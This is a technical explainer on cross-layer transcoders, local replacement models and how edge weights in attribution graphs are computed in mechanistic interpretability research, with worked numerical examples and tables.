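L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

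L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

Here y^ℓ is the original MLP's output, a_i^ℓ is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the norm of that feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this norm, halving a feature's activations and doubling its decoder vectors would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, and c determines how quickly it levels off. Any clearly active feature therefore adds about λ to the penalty, however strong its activation, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

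This penalty is lower when one feature writes to many layers than when separate features each write to one. Suppose that c and all activations are 1, and that nine layers must each receive a contribution of length 1. Nine separate features, one in each layer, would incur a total penalty of 9 tanh(1) λ, or about 6.9λ. A single feature that writes to all nine layers has a joined decoder of length √9 = 3, so its penalty is tanh(3) λ, or about 1.0λ.

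The crosscoder loss added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors first, so it penalized one feature writing to nine layers as much as nine features writing to one layer each. Lindsey and colleagues had already noted that joining the vectors gives a better tradeoff between error and the number of active features in the whole model. The Copenhagen chain collapses partly because the cross-layer transcoder's loss joins them, which penalizes one feature that writes to many layers much less than a series of features that each write to a few. The loss therefore favors the single feature if it predicts the later outputs about as well.

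Ameisen and colleagues found that the features of a cross-layer transcoder vary in how many layers they affect. Some mainly help reconstruct one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

### Results on two models

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in 2024. The smallest CLTs had 300,000 features in total. The largest gave these results:

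| Model | Features in total | Training tokens | Normalized reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

L0 here is the total number of features active per token across all layers. The first layer of the 18-layer model has no MLP, so its CLT has 17 layers, and an L0 of 88 means an average of about five active features per layer. Fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. Haiku's CLT had nearly twice the error, even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active.

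The error fell as the CLTs grew. L0 stayed about the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. L0 would otherwise have increased with the size of the Haiku CLTs, so the researchers had to raise the sparsity penalty for larger ones. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because such values had given interpretable graphs in early trials.

Ameisen and colleagues measured interpretability with two tests judged by Claude. In one, Claude is given texts that activate two randomly chosen features and picks which of the two a new text activates. In the other, Claude is given a feature that is active on only one of two similar prompts and picks the prompt. Larger CLTs scored better on both tests, but they also trained for longer, so the improvement isn't due to size alone.

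Larger CLTs also have narrower features, a problem known as feature splitting. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. One feature in the smallest CLT was active on six of the prompts, but almost half of the "during" features in the largest CLT were active on only one prompt. A researcher who wants a node for the general concept has to group such features by hand.

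### The cost of the extra decoders

A CLT feature in layer ℓ needs L − ℓ + 1 decoder vectors, one for its own layer and one for each later layer. With N features per layer, a CLT has N · L(L + 1)/2 decoder vectors in total, compared with N · L for PLTs. The CLT therefore has more decoder parameters by a factor of (L + 1)/2, which is roughly half the number of layers.

With 17 layers, a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has nine decoder vectors on average, while a feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) has one. Each feature also has one encoder vector, which brings the totals to ten and two. A CLT for the 18-layer model therefore has five times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features.

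This matters for the earlier result that CLTs outperform PLTs, which Ameisen and colleagues obtained with equal numbers of features. Since PLTs are a special case of the CLT, a well-trained CLT of the same size should reconstruct the outputs at least as well. It also takes far more compute to train.

The researchers therefore also compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) using equal training compute. CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance. The researchers concluded that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more efficiently, but said that other groups might find that PLTs need less compute or are easier to implement, and still get interesting results with them.

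With equal training compute, the case for CLTs depends more on simpler graphs than on better reconstruction. Training PLTs with more compute wouldn't remove the chain of "Copenhagen" features, because the transcoder for each layer that amplifies "Copenhagen" would still have to produce it from its own features.

For other groups considering a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost for two models in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google:

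| Model | Features | Training tokens | Floating-point operations | Hours on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

The parameter count explains most of the first figure. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so a feature has an average of 14.5 vectors of that length. Two million features therefore require about 67 billion parameters, far more than Gemma 2 2B itself has. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations for one billion tokens.

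Most of these operations are wasted, since the decoders multiply long lists of activations that are almost all zero. Specialized code called sparse kernels can skip the inactive features, which in principle could cut the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented these kernels. They also suggested that features might share a linear map from each layer to the next, so that each feature wouldn't need its own decoder vector at every later layer.

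Training a CLT also requires more communication between processors. The researchers divide the features among many processors, each of which calculates its own features' share of the reconstructions. The processors then have to add up their shares for all the layers, which takes L times as much network bandwidth as training PLTs. All the training data also has to include activations from every layer of the model.

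### Open CLTs in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic didn't release its training code, and other groups have since built their own. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library that trains CLTs, describes their features automatically and computes attribution graphs. They used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. By the formula above, this CLT has about 20 billion parameters, compared with little more than one billion in Llama 3.2 1B itself.

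CLT-Forge includes the sparse decoding that Anthropic had left out. For each token, it looks up and adds only the decoder vectors of the active features. This is faster than the full matrix multiplication once few enough features are active, and wider dictionaries reach that point sooner. For dictionaries 32 times as wide as the stream, like the one for Llama, the break-even point is about 100 active features. L0 fell below 100 a third of the way through the Llama run, and the library switches methods automatically.

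Storage was another obstacle. Reading precomputed activations from disk is faster than running the model again, but the activations for the Llama run would have filled about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing each number in eight bits and compressing the result. They measured a 12.5% reconstruction error in the stored activations from the rounding.

The CLTs trained with the library explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs of both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The unexplained 20–30% is broadly similar to the 21.7% error on Haiku, though the two groups may calculate the figure slightly differently.

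Google DeepMind released trained CLTs as part of Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection in December and described the CLTs as tools for deciphering multi-step computations. The CLTs cover all layers of the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained them with 256,000 or 512,000 features and target L0 values of 50 and 150.

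Even with sparse kernels, McDougall and colleagues found that multi-layer dictionaries took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, so they started from features they had already trained on individual layers. To avoid the redundancy in their first pools, they chose features layer by layer, from the earliest to the latest. Each time they chose one, they excluded the features in later layers whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector. This removes the later links of an amplification chain before joint training begins. They then started joint training with a high L0 target and lowered it gradually over 50,000 steps.

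McDougall and colleagues released each CLT with and without the linear skip connection that skip transcoders use. The 4B, 12B and 27B models have only per-layer skip transcoders for tracing circuits through all their MLPs. They argue that skip connections also help with features spread across layers, because the linear map can carry a concept forward and leave the features to represent what is new. A layer that only amplified "Copenhagen" might then need no Copenhagen feature. The skip matrix would do the amplifying instead, so the amplification would not show up among the features.

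## How the local replacement model is built

During training, the predictions of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) do not affect the original model. To trace a computation through the CLT's features, researchers must replace the neurons with those features. Ameisen and colleagues first make this substitution directly, producing a replacement model that runs on any prompt. They then correct that model for a single prompt to get the local replacement model.

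### Running the model on reconstructions

In each layer, the replacement model computes the activations of that layer's CLT features from the MLP's input. It then replaces the MLP's output with the summed contributions of the features in that layer and all earlier ones. Attention and normalization work as in the original model, so the replacement model computes its own attention patterns from its own residual stream.

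That stream soon differs from the original model's. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the stream is a single number and the model has two MLPs, each with its own transcoder. The stream starts at 2. In the original model, the first MLP adds 3, and the second reads 5 and adds 4, which makes 9. In the replacement model, the first transcoder adds only 2.5, so the second reads 4.5. The second transcoder would have added 3.6 if it had read 5, but it adds 2.9 when it reads 4.5, so the stream ends at 7.4.

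The final shortfall is 1.6. The transcoders' errors on correct inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, account for 0.9 of it, and the other 0.7 arises because the second transcoder received the wrong input. In a real model, the altered stream also changes the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, and all of these errors can build up over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs only on activations from the original model, so the replacement model also gives them inputs of a kind that was absent from their training data.

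As a simple test, the researchers checked how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features, the tokens matched on about 50% of a diverse set of prompts resembling pretraining text. The match rate was lower for smaller CLTs and for per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features.

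The 50% figure applies to a filtered set of prompts, so it is not an estimate for ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts and target tokens at random from an open-source dataset, then kept only the cases in which the original model predicted the target correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit was meant to remove "boring" tokens, on which the replacement model would probably have agreed with the original more often. Agreement would probably have been lower on tokens that the original gets wrong, because in those cases it often gives no token a much higher probability than the rest.

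Agreement on the top token is also a harsh test in one way and a lenient one in another. A single bad reconstruction anywhere in the network can change the answer, but two models can share a top token and still give it very different probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, include a more gradual measure called loss recovery:

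loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

Each L is the test loss with the reconstructions, an uninformative replacement such as zeros, or the original activations in place. A score near 1 means that the reconstructions preserve most of the information the model uses.

On half of these prompts, a graph drawn through the plain replacement model would explain an answer that the original model didn't give. On the rest, the answers would match, but the activations leading to them would still differ from the original's.

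### Correcting the model for one prompt

The local replacement model removes this discrepancy for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a recording of the original model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its residual stream, MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators.
2. Substitute the CLT for the MLPs, as in the replacement model.
3. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values, so that the model no longer computes them.
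4. At every layer and token position, add an error term to the CLT's output.

If y^ℓ_t is the original MLP's output at layer ℓ and position t, and ŷ^ℓ_t is the CLT's reconstruction of it, the error term is

e^ℓ_t = y^ℓ_t − ŷ^ℓ_t

In the example with two MLPs, the first transcoder adds 2.5 and its error term adds 0.5, so the stream reaches 5, as in the original. The second transcoder now reads 5 and adds 3.6. Its error term adds 0.4, and the stream ends at 9.

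The reconstruction in the formula must come from running the CLT on the original model's recorded stream. If it came from a run of the plain replacement model, the second error term would be 4 − 2.9 = 1.1. But the first correction would already have fixed the second transcoder's input, so adding 1.1 would overcorrect and the stream would end at 9.7.

Each error term is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream. For a 20-token prompt and the 17-layer CLT of the 18-layer model, there are 340 error terms. The error terms, attention patterns and denominators are all held constant. Only the CLT's weights and the remaining weights of the original model are the same for every prompt. Changing a word requires recording these constants again from that word onwards. The values at earlier positions stay the same because each position in these models attends only to itself and the positions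 before it.

### Why every activation matches

With these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations on the prompt, and therefore its logits. The proof goes layer by layer.

Both models start from the same token embeddings, so their residual streams match at the input to the first layer. Suppose the streams match at every token position up to the input of layer ℓ. The attention heads in that layer then read the same vectors, divide them by the same normalization denominators, apply the same OV matrices (which determine what a head copies) and average the results using the same attention pattern. Their outputs therefore match, and so does the input to the MLP position.

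The CLT features of layer ℓ read this input through their usual encoder vectors, and so they have the same activations as when the CLT ran on the recorded stream. This is also true of the features in earlier layers, since by assumption their inputs matched. The reconstruction at layer ℓ depends only on these two groups of features, so it equals the recorded ŷ^ℓ_t. Adding the error term gives

ŷ^ℓ_t + (y^ℓ_t − ŷ^ℓ_t) = y^ℓ_t

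This is the original MLP's output, so the streams agree at the input to layer ℓ + 1. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the final normalization and the final matrix act on identical vectors and produce identical logits.

The error terms alone make the local replacement model match the original model. Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators is not needed for this match, because recomputing them from the same residual stream would give the recorded values. Freezing matters for analyzing how one feature's activation depends on another's, because it keeps that dependence linear.

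### What the match does not show

The proof holds for any CLT encoder and decoder weights, including the random ones from which training starts. An untrained CLT would add meaningless output to the residual stream at every layer, and the error terms would cancel it and supply the correct output.

In the extreme case, a CLT's decoder vectors are all zero. Its reconstructions are then zero, so each error term is the whole MLP output. The resulting local replacement model matches the original perfectly because it simply adds the recorded MLP outputs back in. A graph made from it would show no influence from any feature.

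The increase from 50% agreement to an exact match is therefore not evidence that the features describe the original model better. With the error terms included, any CLT would score perfectly on measures such as loss recovery, so these scores are informative only without the error terms. Barez and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way may cover only part of the model's mechanism, because CLTs only approximate the MLPs.

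Small error terms are more encouraging, but they don't establish how the original model works. The earlier example of a neuron that outputs only the part of its input above 1, with two sources that each supply 1, shows why. If the two sources are always active or inactive together in the training text, a transcoder feature can copy the value of the first source, ignore the second, and still match the neuron's output, which is 1 when both are active and 0 when neither is. The feature has zero error on every such prompt, and a graph would attribute the output entirely to the first source, even though the neuron needs both. If a researcher switches off only the second source, the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0 while the feature's stays at 1.

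Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with no error on its training distribution might still have learned a different function from the MLPs, and would then make large errors on unusual inputs. They hope that varied training data and the requirement that the CLT reconstruct the MLP outputs at each layer, instead of only the model's final output, make this less likely, but they say they can't guarantee it.

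The local replacement model is similar to a Taylor approximation, which closely matches a complicated function near a chosen point but diverges from it farther away. Here the point is the prompt, and moving away from it means changing some of the activations.

Comparing the local replacement model to a tangent line slightly overstates how closely it follows the original model. A tangent line, the first-order Taylor approximation, matches both the function's value and its slope at the chosen point, but the error terms guarantee only a matching value. In the neuron example, a small decrease in the second source lowers the neuron's output by the same amount and leaves the feature's output unchanged, so the two outputs differ immediately. The fixed attention patterns cause further differences because the original model's attention patterns would respond to the change.

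One therefore has to make the same change in both models and see whether they respond similarly. Ameisen and colleagues use such perturbation experiments to measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the two models respond alike.

### One network across all the tokens

Ameisen and colleagues describe the finished local replacement model as a single, very large neural network that spans the whole prompt. Its inputs are one vector per token, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Its neurons are the CLT features active at each position, so a feature active on three tokens counts as three neurons. The error terms act like biases because they feed into later neurons but receive no input.

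The weight between two neurons is the sum of all linear paths from one to the other. A path can run along the residual stream at one position or pass through the fixed attention of one or more heads to a later position, but it cannot pass through another feature. In the acronym prompt, for example, a feature in an early layer at "Digital" can connect directly to a feature in a much later layer at the last token, and every head that could carry the signal there contributes to the weight. The weight holds only for this prompt because it depends on the prompt's attention patterns and normalization denominators.

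Any active feature in this network can connect to any feature in a later layer at the same or a later token position, whereas neurons in an ordinary layered network connect only to the next layer. The 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 1,760 feature neurons. Ameisen and colleagues report that the number of connections can reach the millions even for short prompts.

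The only nonlinearities left are the feature thresholds. As long as no feature crosses its threshold in either direction, the whole network is linear.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss what happens to the complexity of the original model. Some of it reappears as paths of several steps, in which features act on one another in turn and each applies its threshold. They consider this the best outcome because a person can follow such paths. A significant amount remains in the frozen attention patterns and denominators, which the graph takes as given. Some may be lost where the CLT has learned a linear shortcut that is usually correct, such as the feature that copies one source of a two-source neuron.

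### An earlier use of error terms

The idea of keeping the unexplained remainder as part of the model predates the local replacement model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used it to find circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and wrote each activation vector x as

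x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

The sum runs over the SAE's features, each with an activation f_i and a direction v_i. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since the two sides of the equation are equal by definition, one can treat the features and the error as parts of the model's own computation. Marks and colleagues made both into nodes of the graph and reported that the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

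In their graphs, though, the original MLPs still sit between the SAE features, so the researchers had to estimate one node's effect on another from gradients, usually averaging over several intermediate activation values to improve the estimate. Direct effects in the local replacement model are exact.

They also tested what the error nodes do on subject-verb agreement, a task Arora and colleagues later used. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But each error node is a vector with hundreds of dimensions, so counting it as one node understates the size of the feature circuits. The "neurons" were also coordinates of the model's activation vectors, not the hidden neurons of the MLPs, which give much smaller circuits.

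Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage. This is mildly reassuring for attribution graphs, whose error terms represent only missing MLP output, but the result comes from a tiny model and from SAEs rather than transcoders.

In another test they kept all the errors and removed feature nodes instead. Removing only a few eliminated the model's performance on the task, so the errors alone were not sufficient. They also noticed that better SAEs led to circuits in which error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect, and suggested using this share as a measure of SAE quality.

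### The same construction with per-layer transcoders

The construction does not require a cross-layer transcoder. With one transcoder per layer, the reconstruction at layer ℓ depends only on that layer's features, which makes the proof a little shorter. The construction also works with ordinary neurons, in which case every error term is zero.

Much of the work on open models uses *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library that builds attribution graphs from either kind of transcoder. Given a prompt, it computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and observe how the output changes. It supports these models:

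| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | – |

Every model in the table with more than 2 billion parameters has only per-layer transcoders, except GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Users can run the library's main tutorial on a free online GPU.

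In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study whether the Qwen-3 models choose a word before they output it. The study's per-layer transcoders, which take less memory to run than CLTs, read each MLP's input after normalization and apply an ordinary ReLU.

They build the local replacement model in two stages. First they replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the error term. At this point, they say, the model already behaves identically to the original, though only on the given input. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators by detaching them, a software operation that makes the program treat a computed value as a constant when it calculates gradients. They detach the feature activations as well, so that a gradient measures only the direct effect of one feature on another and not effects that run through a third. (Their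 appendix writes the error with both signs in different places, but only the MLP's output minus the reconstruction gives an exact match.)

Computing a graph this way takes only a minute or two, even for a 14-billion-parameter model. To fit graphs in memory, the researchers include only the most influential features, up to 7,500. They trace back from either the smallest set of likely next tokens with a combined probability of 95% or the ten most likely tokens, whichever is smaller.

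For example, Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Its graph contains features for "accountant", which has not yet appeared in the text. These features activate others that promote saying "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen checked this account on the original model by editing its MLP outputs. Across examples in which the models had correctly chosen "an", setting the planned word's features to zero made "an" less likely.

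## What an edge between two features means

A huge number of linear paths can connect two features in the local replacement model. The attribution graph combines them into a single edge, whose weight is the amount the source feature contributed to the target feature's preactivation on the given prompt.

### The formula for an edge weight

Take a source feature s in layer ℓ_s with activation a_s, and a target feature t in a later layer ℓ_t. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the source has a decoder vector f_dec^ℓ for its own layer and for each later layer ℓ. The target reads its layer's MLP input with the encoder vector f_enc. The MLP in that layer has not added its output yet, so only what the source writes to layers ℓ_s through ℓ_t − 1 can reach the target. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge weight as

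A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

w_{s→t} = Σ_{ℓ=ℓ_s}^{ℓ_t−1} (J_ℓ f_dec^ℓ) · f_enc

Here J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It maps a vector from the MLP output of layer ℓ, at the source's token position, to the target's input at the target's position. The Jacobian of an ordinary transformer only describes very small changes. This Jacobian is the same for changes of any size because the attention patterns and normalization denominators are frozen and no path goes through the MLPs. It can therefore be applied to the source's full output.

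*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) uses the same formula and specifies that the Jacobian starts at an MLP output and ends at an MLP input. Attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so whatever the source writes to layer ℓ can pass through attention heads in layers ℓ + 1 to ℓ_t, but not through the heads in layer ℓ.

The formula changes only slightly for the other edges. A token embedding or an error term is a single vector v, with no separate activation or list of decoder vectors, so its edge weight is (J v) · f_enc. When the target is an output token, the token's unembedding vector (its row in the final matrix) replaces f_enc. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average of all the unembedding vectors from this vector. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the subtraction removes the part of a contribution that doesn't affect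 them.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and every normalization denominator is 1. A source feature in layer 1 has activation 2. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0.5, −0.5) for layer 2. The target feature in layer 3 has encoder vector (1, −1).

If both features are at the same token position and we ignore attention for now, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, because the residual stream carries vectors forward unchanged. The two decoder vectors add up to (1.5, −0.5), and the inner product of this sum with (1, −1) is 2. Multiplying by the activation gives an edge weight of 4, half from each of the two layers.

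If the target is at a later token, the signal has to go through an attention head, because the residual stream doesn't connect different positions. Suppose one head in layer 3 attends to the source's position with a weight of 0.4, and its OV matrix is the identity, so it copies vectors unchanged. The source has written to both layers by the time this head reads the stream. The head passes on 0.4 of the total, which gives an edge weight of 1.6.

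If the same head is in layer 2 instead, it reads the stream before the layer-2 MLP adds to it. The head can therefore carry only what the source wrote to layer 1, and the edge weight is 0.8.

| Route from source to target | From the layer-1 write | From the layer-2 write | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, same position | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Head in layer 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Head in layer 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

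### All the paths through attention

In a real model, many heads in many layers can carry the signal. In an appendix, Ameisen and colleagues write the Jacobian as a sum over every possible path:

J_ℓ = Σ_p π_p

A path takes one step for each attention layer between the source's write and the target. At each step it either stays in the residual stream, which multiplies the vector by the identity matrix, or goes through one head. Going through a head from position j to position i multiplies the vector by A_ij W_O W_V, the attention weight times the head's OV matrix. The matrix π_p is the product of the matrices for all the steps on path p.

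Some paths pass through several heads. In the example, suppose a layer-2 head copies from the source's position to a token in between with a weight of 0.4, and a layer-3 head copies from that token to the target's position with a weight of 0.5. If both heads have identity OV matrices, this path adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the edge.

Normalization adds one more factor, which the printed expansion leaves out. Each head reads a normalized stream, so every step through a head also divides by the frozen denominator at the position it copies from. If the transcoder also reads normalized vectors, the contribution is divided once more at the target. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* treats each normalization as multiplication by a constant, estimated by comparing the vector's length before and after. If normalization shrinks a vector from length 50 to length 10, every contribution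 to it shrinks to a fifth.

The number of paths grows very quickly. With 12 heads in each layer and ten attention layers between source and target, there are 13 choices at each of ten steps. That makes about 138 billion paths, even for two features at the same position. (Heads can attend to their own position, so even these edges usually include some attention.)

Dunefsky and colleagues follow paths one at a time, backwards from the target. They take the inner product of the target's vector with each earlier component's output, choose one component, work out which direction in its input matters, and repeat. This keeps the paths separate, so a researcher can see which head a contribution went through. Similarly, *Circuit Insights* (2025) measures how much each earlier token contributed to a feature through a particular head.

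An attribution graph adds up all the paths between two features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this discards interesting structure. Some attention heads have recognizable functions. Successor heads, for example, map a number or a day to the next one. An edge from "Monday" to "say Tuesday" would look the same whether a successor head had carried the signal or a dozen unrelated heads had each carried a little of it.

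### One backward pass for each target

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients in neural networks, adds up all the paths layer by layer, so a program doesn't have to go through 138 billion paths for every pair of features, which would be infeasible. The program only has to detach the right quantities, an operation also called a stop-gradient, so that backpropagation treats them as constants.

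To see what a stop-gradient does, let y = x · x, with x = 3. The output is 9 and the gradient is 6. Multiplying the gradient by x gives 18, twice the output, because the full product is attributed to each factor. A stop-gradient on the second factor leaves the output at 9 but treats that factor as the constant 3 when computing the gradient. The gradient is then 3, and multiplying it by x gives 9. Attention heads have the same problem because they multiply attention weights by copied vectors, and both depend on the residual stream.

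To find all the edges into one target, the program:

1. runs the original model on the prompt and records the attention patterns, normalization denominators, feature activations and error terms;
2. places the target's encoder vector at the target's input, as the starting gradient;
3. runs backpropagation through the residual connections and the OV matrices, with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the denominators and the MLP outputs;
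4. takes the inner product of the gradient at each layer and position with whatever each source wrote there.

In the example with the layer-3 head, the program starts with (1, −1) at the target. Going backwards through the head multiplies this vector by 0.4, so the gradient at the source's position is (0.4, −0.4). The source wrote 2 × (1, 0) to layer 1 and 2 × (0.5, −0.5) to layer 2. Each has an inner product of 0.8 with the gradient, and their sum is the edge weight, 1.6.

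The stop-gradient on the MLP outputs makes the edges direct. Without it, the gradient would also flow back through the original MLPs and include effects that other features are supposed to account for.

One backward pass gives every edge into the target, whatever the type of source. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, computes its three types of edge in one such pass. The diffusion models it studies scale and shift their activations by quantities that the method also has to freeze. A complete graph takes one pass for each active feature and each output token, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of active features. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the outputs and compute incoming edges only for the features that seem most influential.

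### Incoming edges add up to the preactivation

Since everything between the features is linear, a target's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edge weights, plus any constant bias b_t:

h_t = b_t + Σ_s A_{s→t}

The sum runs over all the features, embeddings and error terms that can reach the target. Ameisen and colleagues describe the preactivation as the sum of the incoming edges, but their formula sums w_{s→t} instead of A_{s→t}, which leaves out the source activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes the activations in the sum but has no bias term, although its transcoders have biases. Dunefsky and colleagues treat constant bias vectors as sources, alongside the token embeddings.

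Return to the case in which both features are at the same position, and the edge is 4. Suppose that the target also has an edge of 0.3 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error node, and no bias. Its preactivation is

4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 3.8

The formula as printed would give 2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.8. If the target's threshold is 1, the preactivation exceeds it and the JumpReLU passes it on unchanged, so the target's activation is 3.8.

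If a researcher removes the source, the preactivation falls by exactly 4, to −0.2. This is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0, a drop of 3.8, which is slightly less than the edge weight. Halving the source's activation instead would lower both the preactivation and the activation by 2, to 1.8, because the target would stay active.

The target's preactivation and activation stop moving together when the source's activation reaches 0.6. At that point the preactivation equals the threshold, and the target's activation jumps from about 1 to 0. Edge weights therefore measure how much input a feature received, but readers also need the threshold to determine the feature's activation.

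### How to read an edge

An edge weight measures how much the source contributes to the target on one prompt. It changes with the source's activation and, when the source and target are at different token positions, with the attention pattern. So an edge from "Michael Jordan" to the output "basketball" is evidence about how the model completed one sentence, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the same connection whenever it names a sport.

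A large contribution also isn't always necessary to activate the target. If the target had another incoming edge of 3, it would stay active without the source, with a preactivation of 2.8. A feature normally has many sources. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues published for the acronym "DAG" includes a feature that promotes "DA" followed by another letter. Its largest inputs are a "digital" feature (0.098), an "analyses" feature (0.083), and an error node (0.071), followed by dozens of smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues name the large number of inputs as one reason it is hard to state briefly what made a feature active.

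An active target can also have negative edges into it. In the same graph, the input to one "say DAG" feature that is largest in magnitude is −0.153, from a feature for the letter "n" at the start of a word, while the strongest positive input is 0.068. The "n" feature reduced the target's activation, but the positive inputs together outweighed it. In the basketball graph, features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

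An edge is "direct" if the signal passes through no other feature, though it can still cross several layers and attention heads. A feature's total effect also includes indirect paths, which can work against the direct edge. Suppose the source in the example is also the only thing keeping a layer-2 feature active, and this second feature has an edge of −1 to the target. Removing the source then removes both contributions, so the target's preactivation falls by 3 instead of 4. Ameisen and colleagues report that features often influence each other through several paths of different lengths, and sometimes of opposite signs.

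What an edge leaves out depends on the type of transcoder. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), a feature writes only to its own layer, so the sum over layers has one term. Yang and colleagues write it as

w_{s→t} = f_dec · (J f_enc)

with the Jacobian carrying the encoder vector backwards. The signal in a PLT edge bypasses every MLP between the source and the target. If the original model's layer-2 MLP processed the signal on the way, the graph shows this as a separate feature in layer 2, with one edge leading in and another leading out.

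An edge between CLT features can include processing by the MLPs between them. Half of the edge weight of 4 comes from the source's layer-2 decoder vector, which helps predict the output of the layer-2 MLP. In the original model, that MLP may have computed its output from what the source's layer had written, in which case the CLT graph shows two steps as one direct edge.

The edge also doesn't show how much the source contributed at each layer. A source with the same activation of 2, but with decoder vectors (2, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 0) for layer 2, would also have an edge of 4. The graph gives only the total, but a researcher can tell the two cases apart by looking at each term of the sum. The difference matters when attention is involved, because the second source would have an edge of 1.6 through the layer-2 head, twice that of the original source.

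Edges between positions show what information the attention heads moved, but not why the heads attended where they did. If a feature mainly directs attention, its edges can be close to zero.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

A circuit diagram would be much more useful if it applied to every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the ideal as interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that are valid everywhere, and say that attribution graphs fall short of it because their connections are only valid locally. Part of each edge does stay the same, though. It is the virtual weight, which connects two features through the residual stream alone:

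V_st = (Σ_{ℓ=ℓ_s}^{ℓ_t−1} f_dec^ℓ) · f_enc

This is the CLT version of the inner product that Dunefsky and colleagues used to rank the inputs to a feature. Several papers, including *DifFRACT*, also use the name for w_{s→t}, which depends on the prompt.

In the two-dimensional example, the virtual weight is 2, even when the source is inactive or the target is at a different position. When the features are active at the same position, multiplying the virtual weight by the source's activation gives the part of the edge that runs through the residual stream, apart from normalization. The rest of the edge runs through attention. The edges of 1.6 and 0.8 between positions run entirely through attention.

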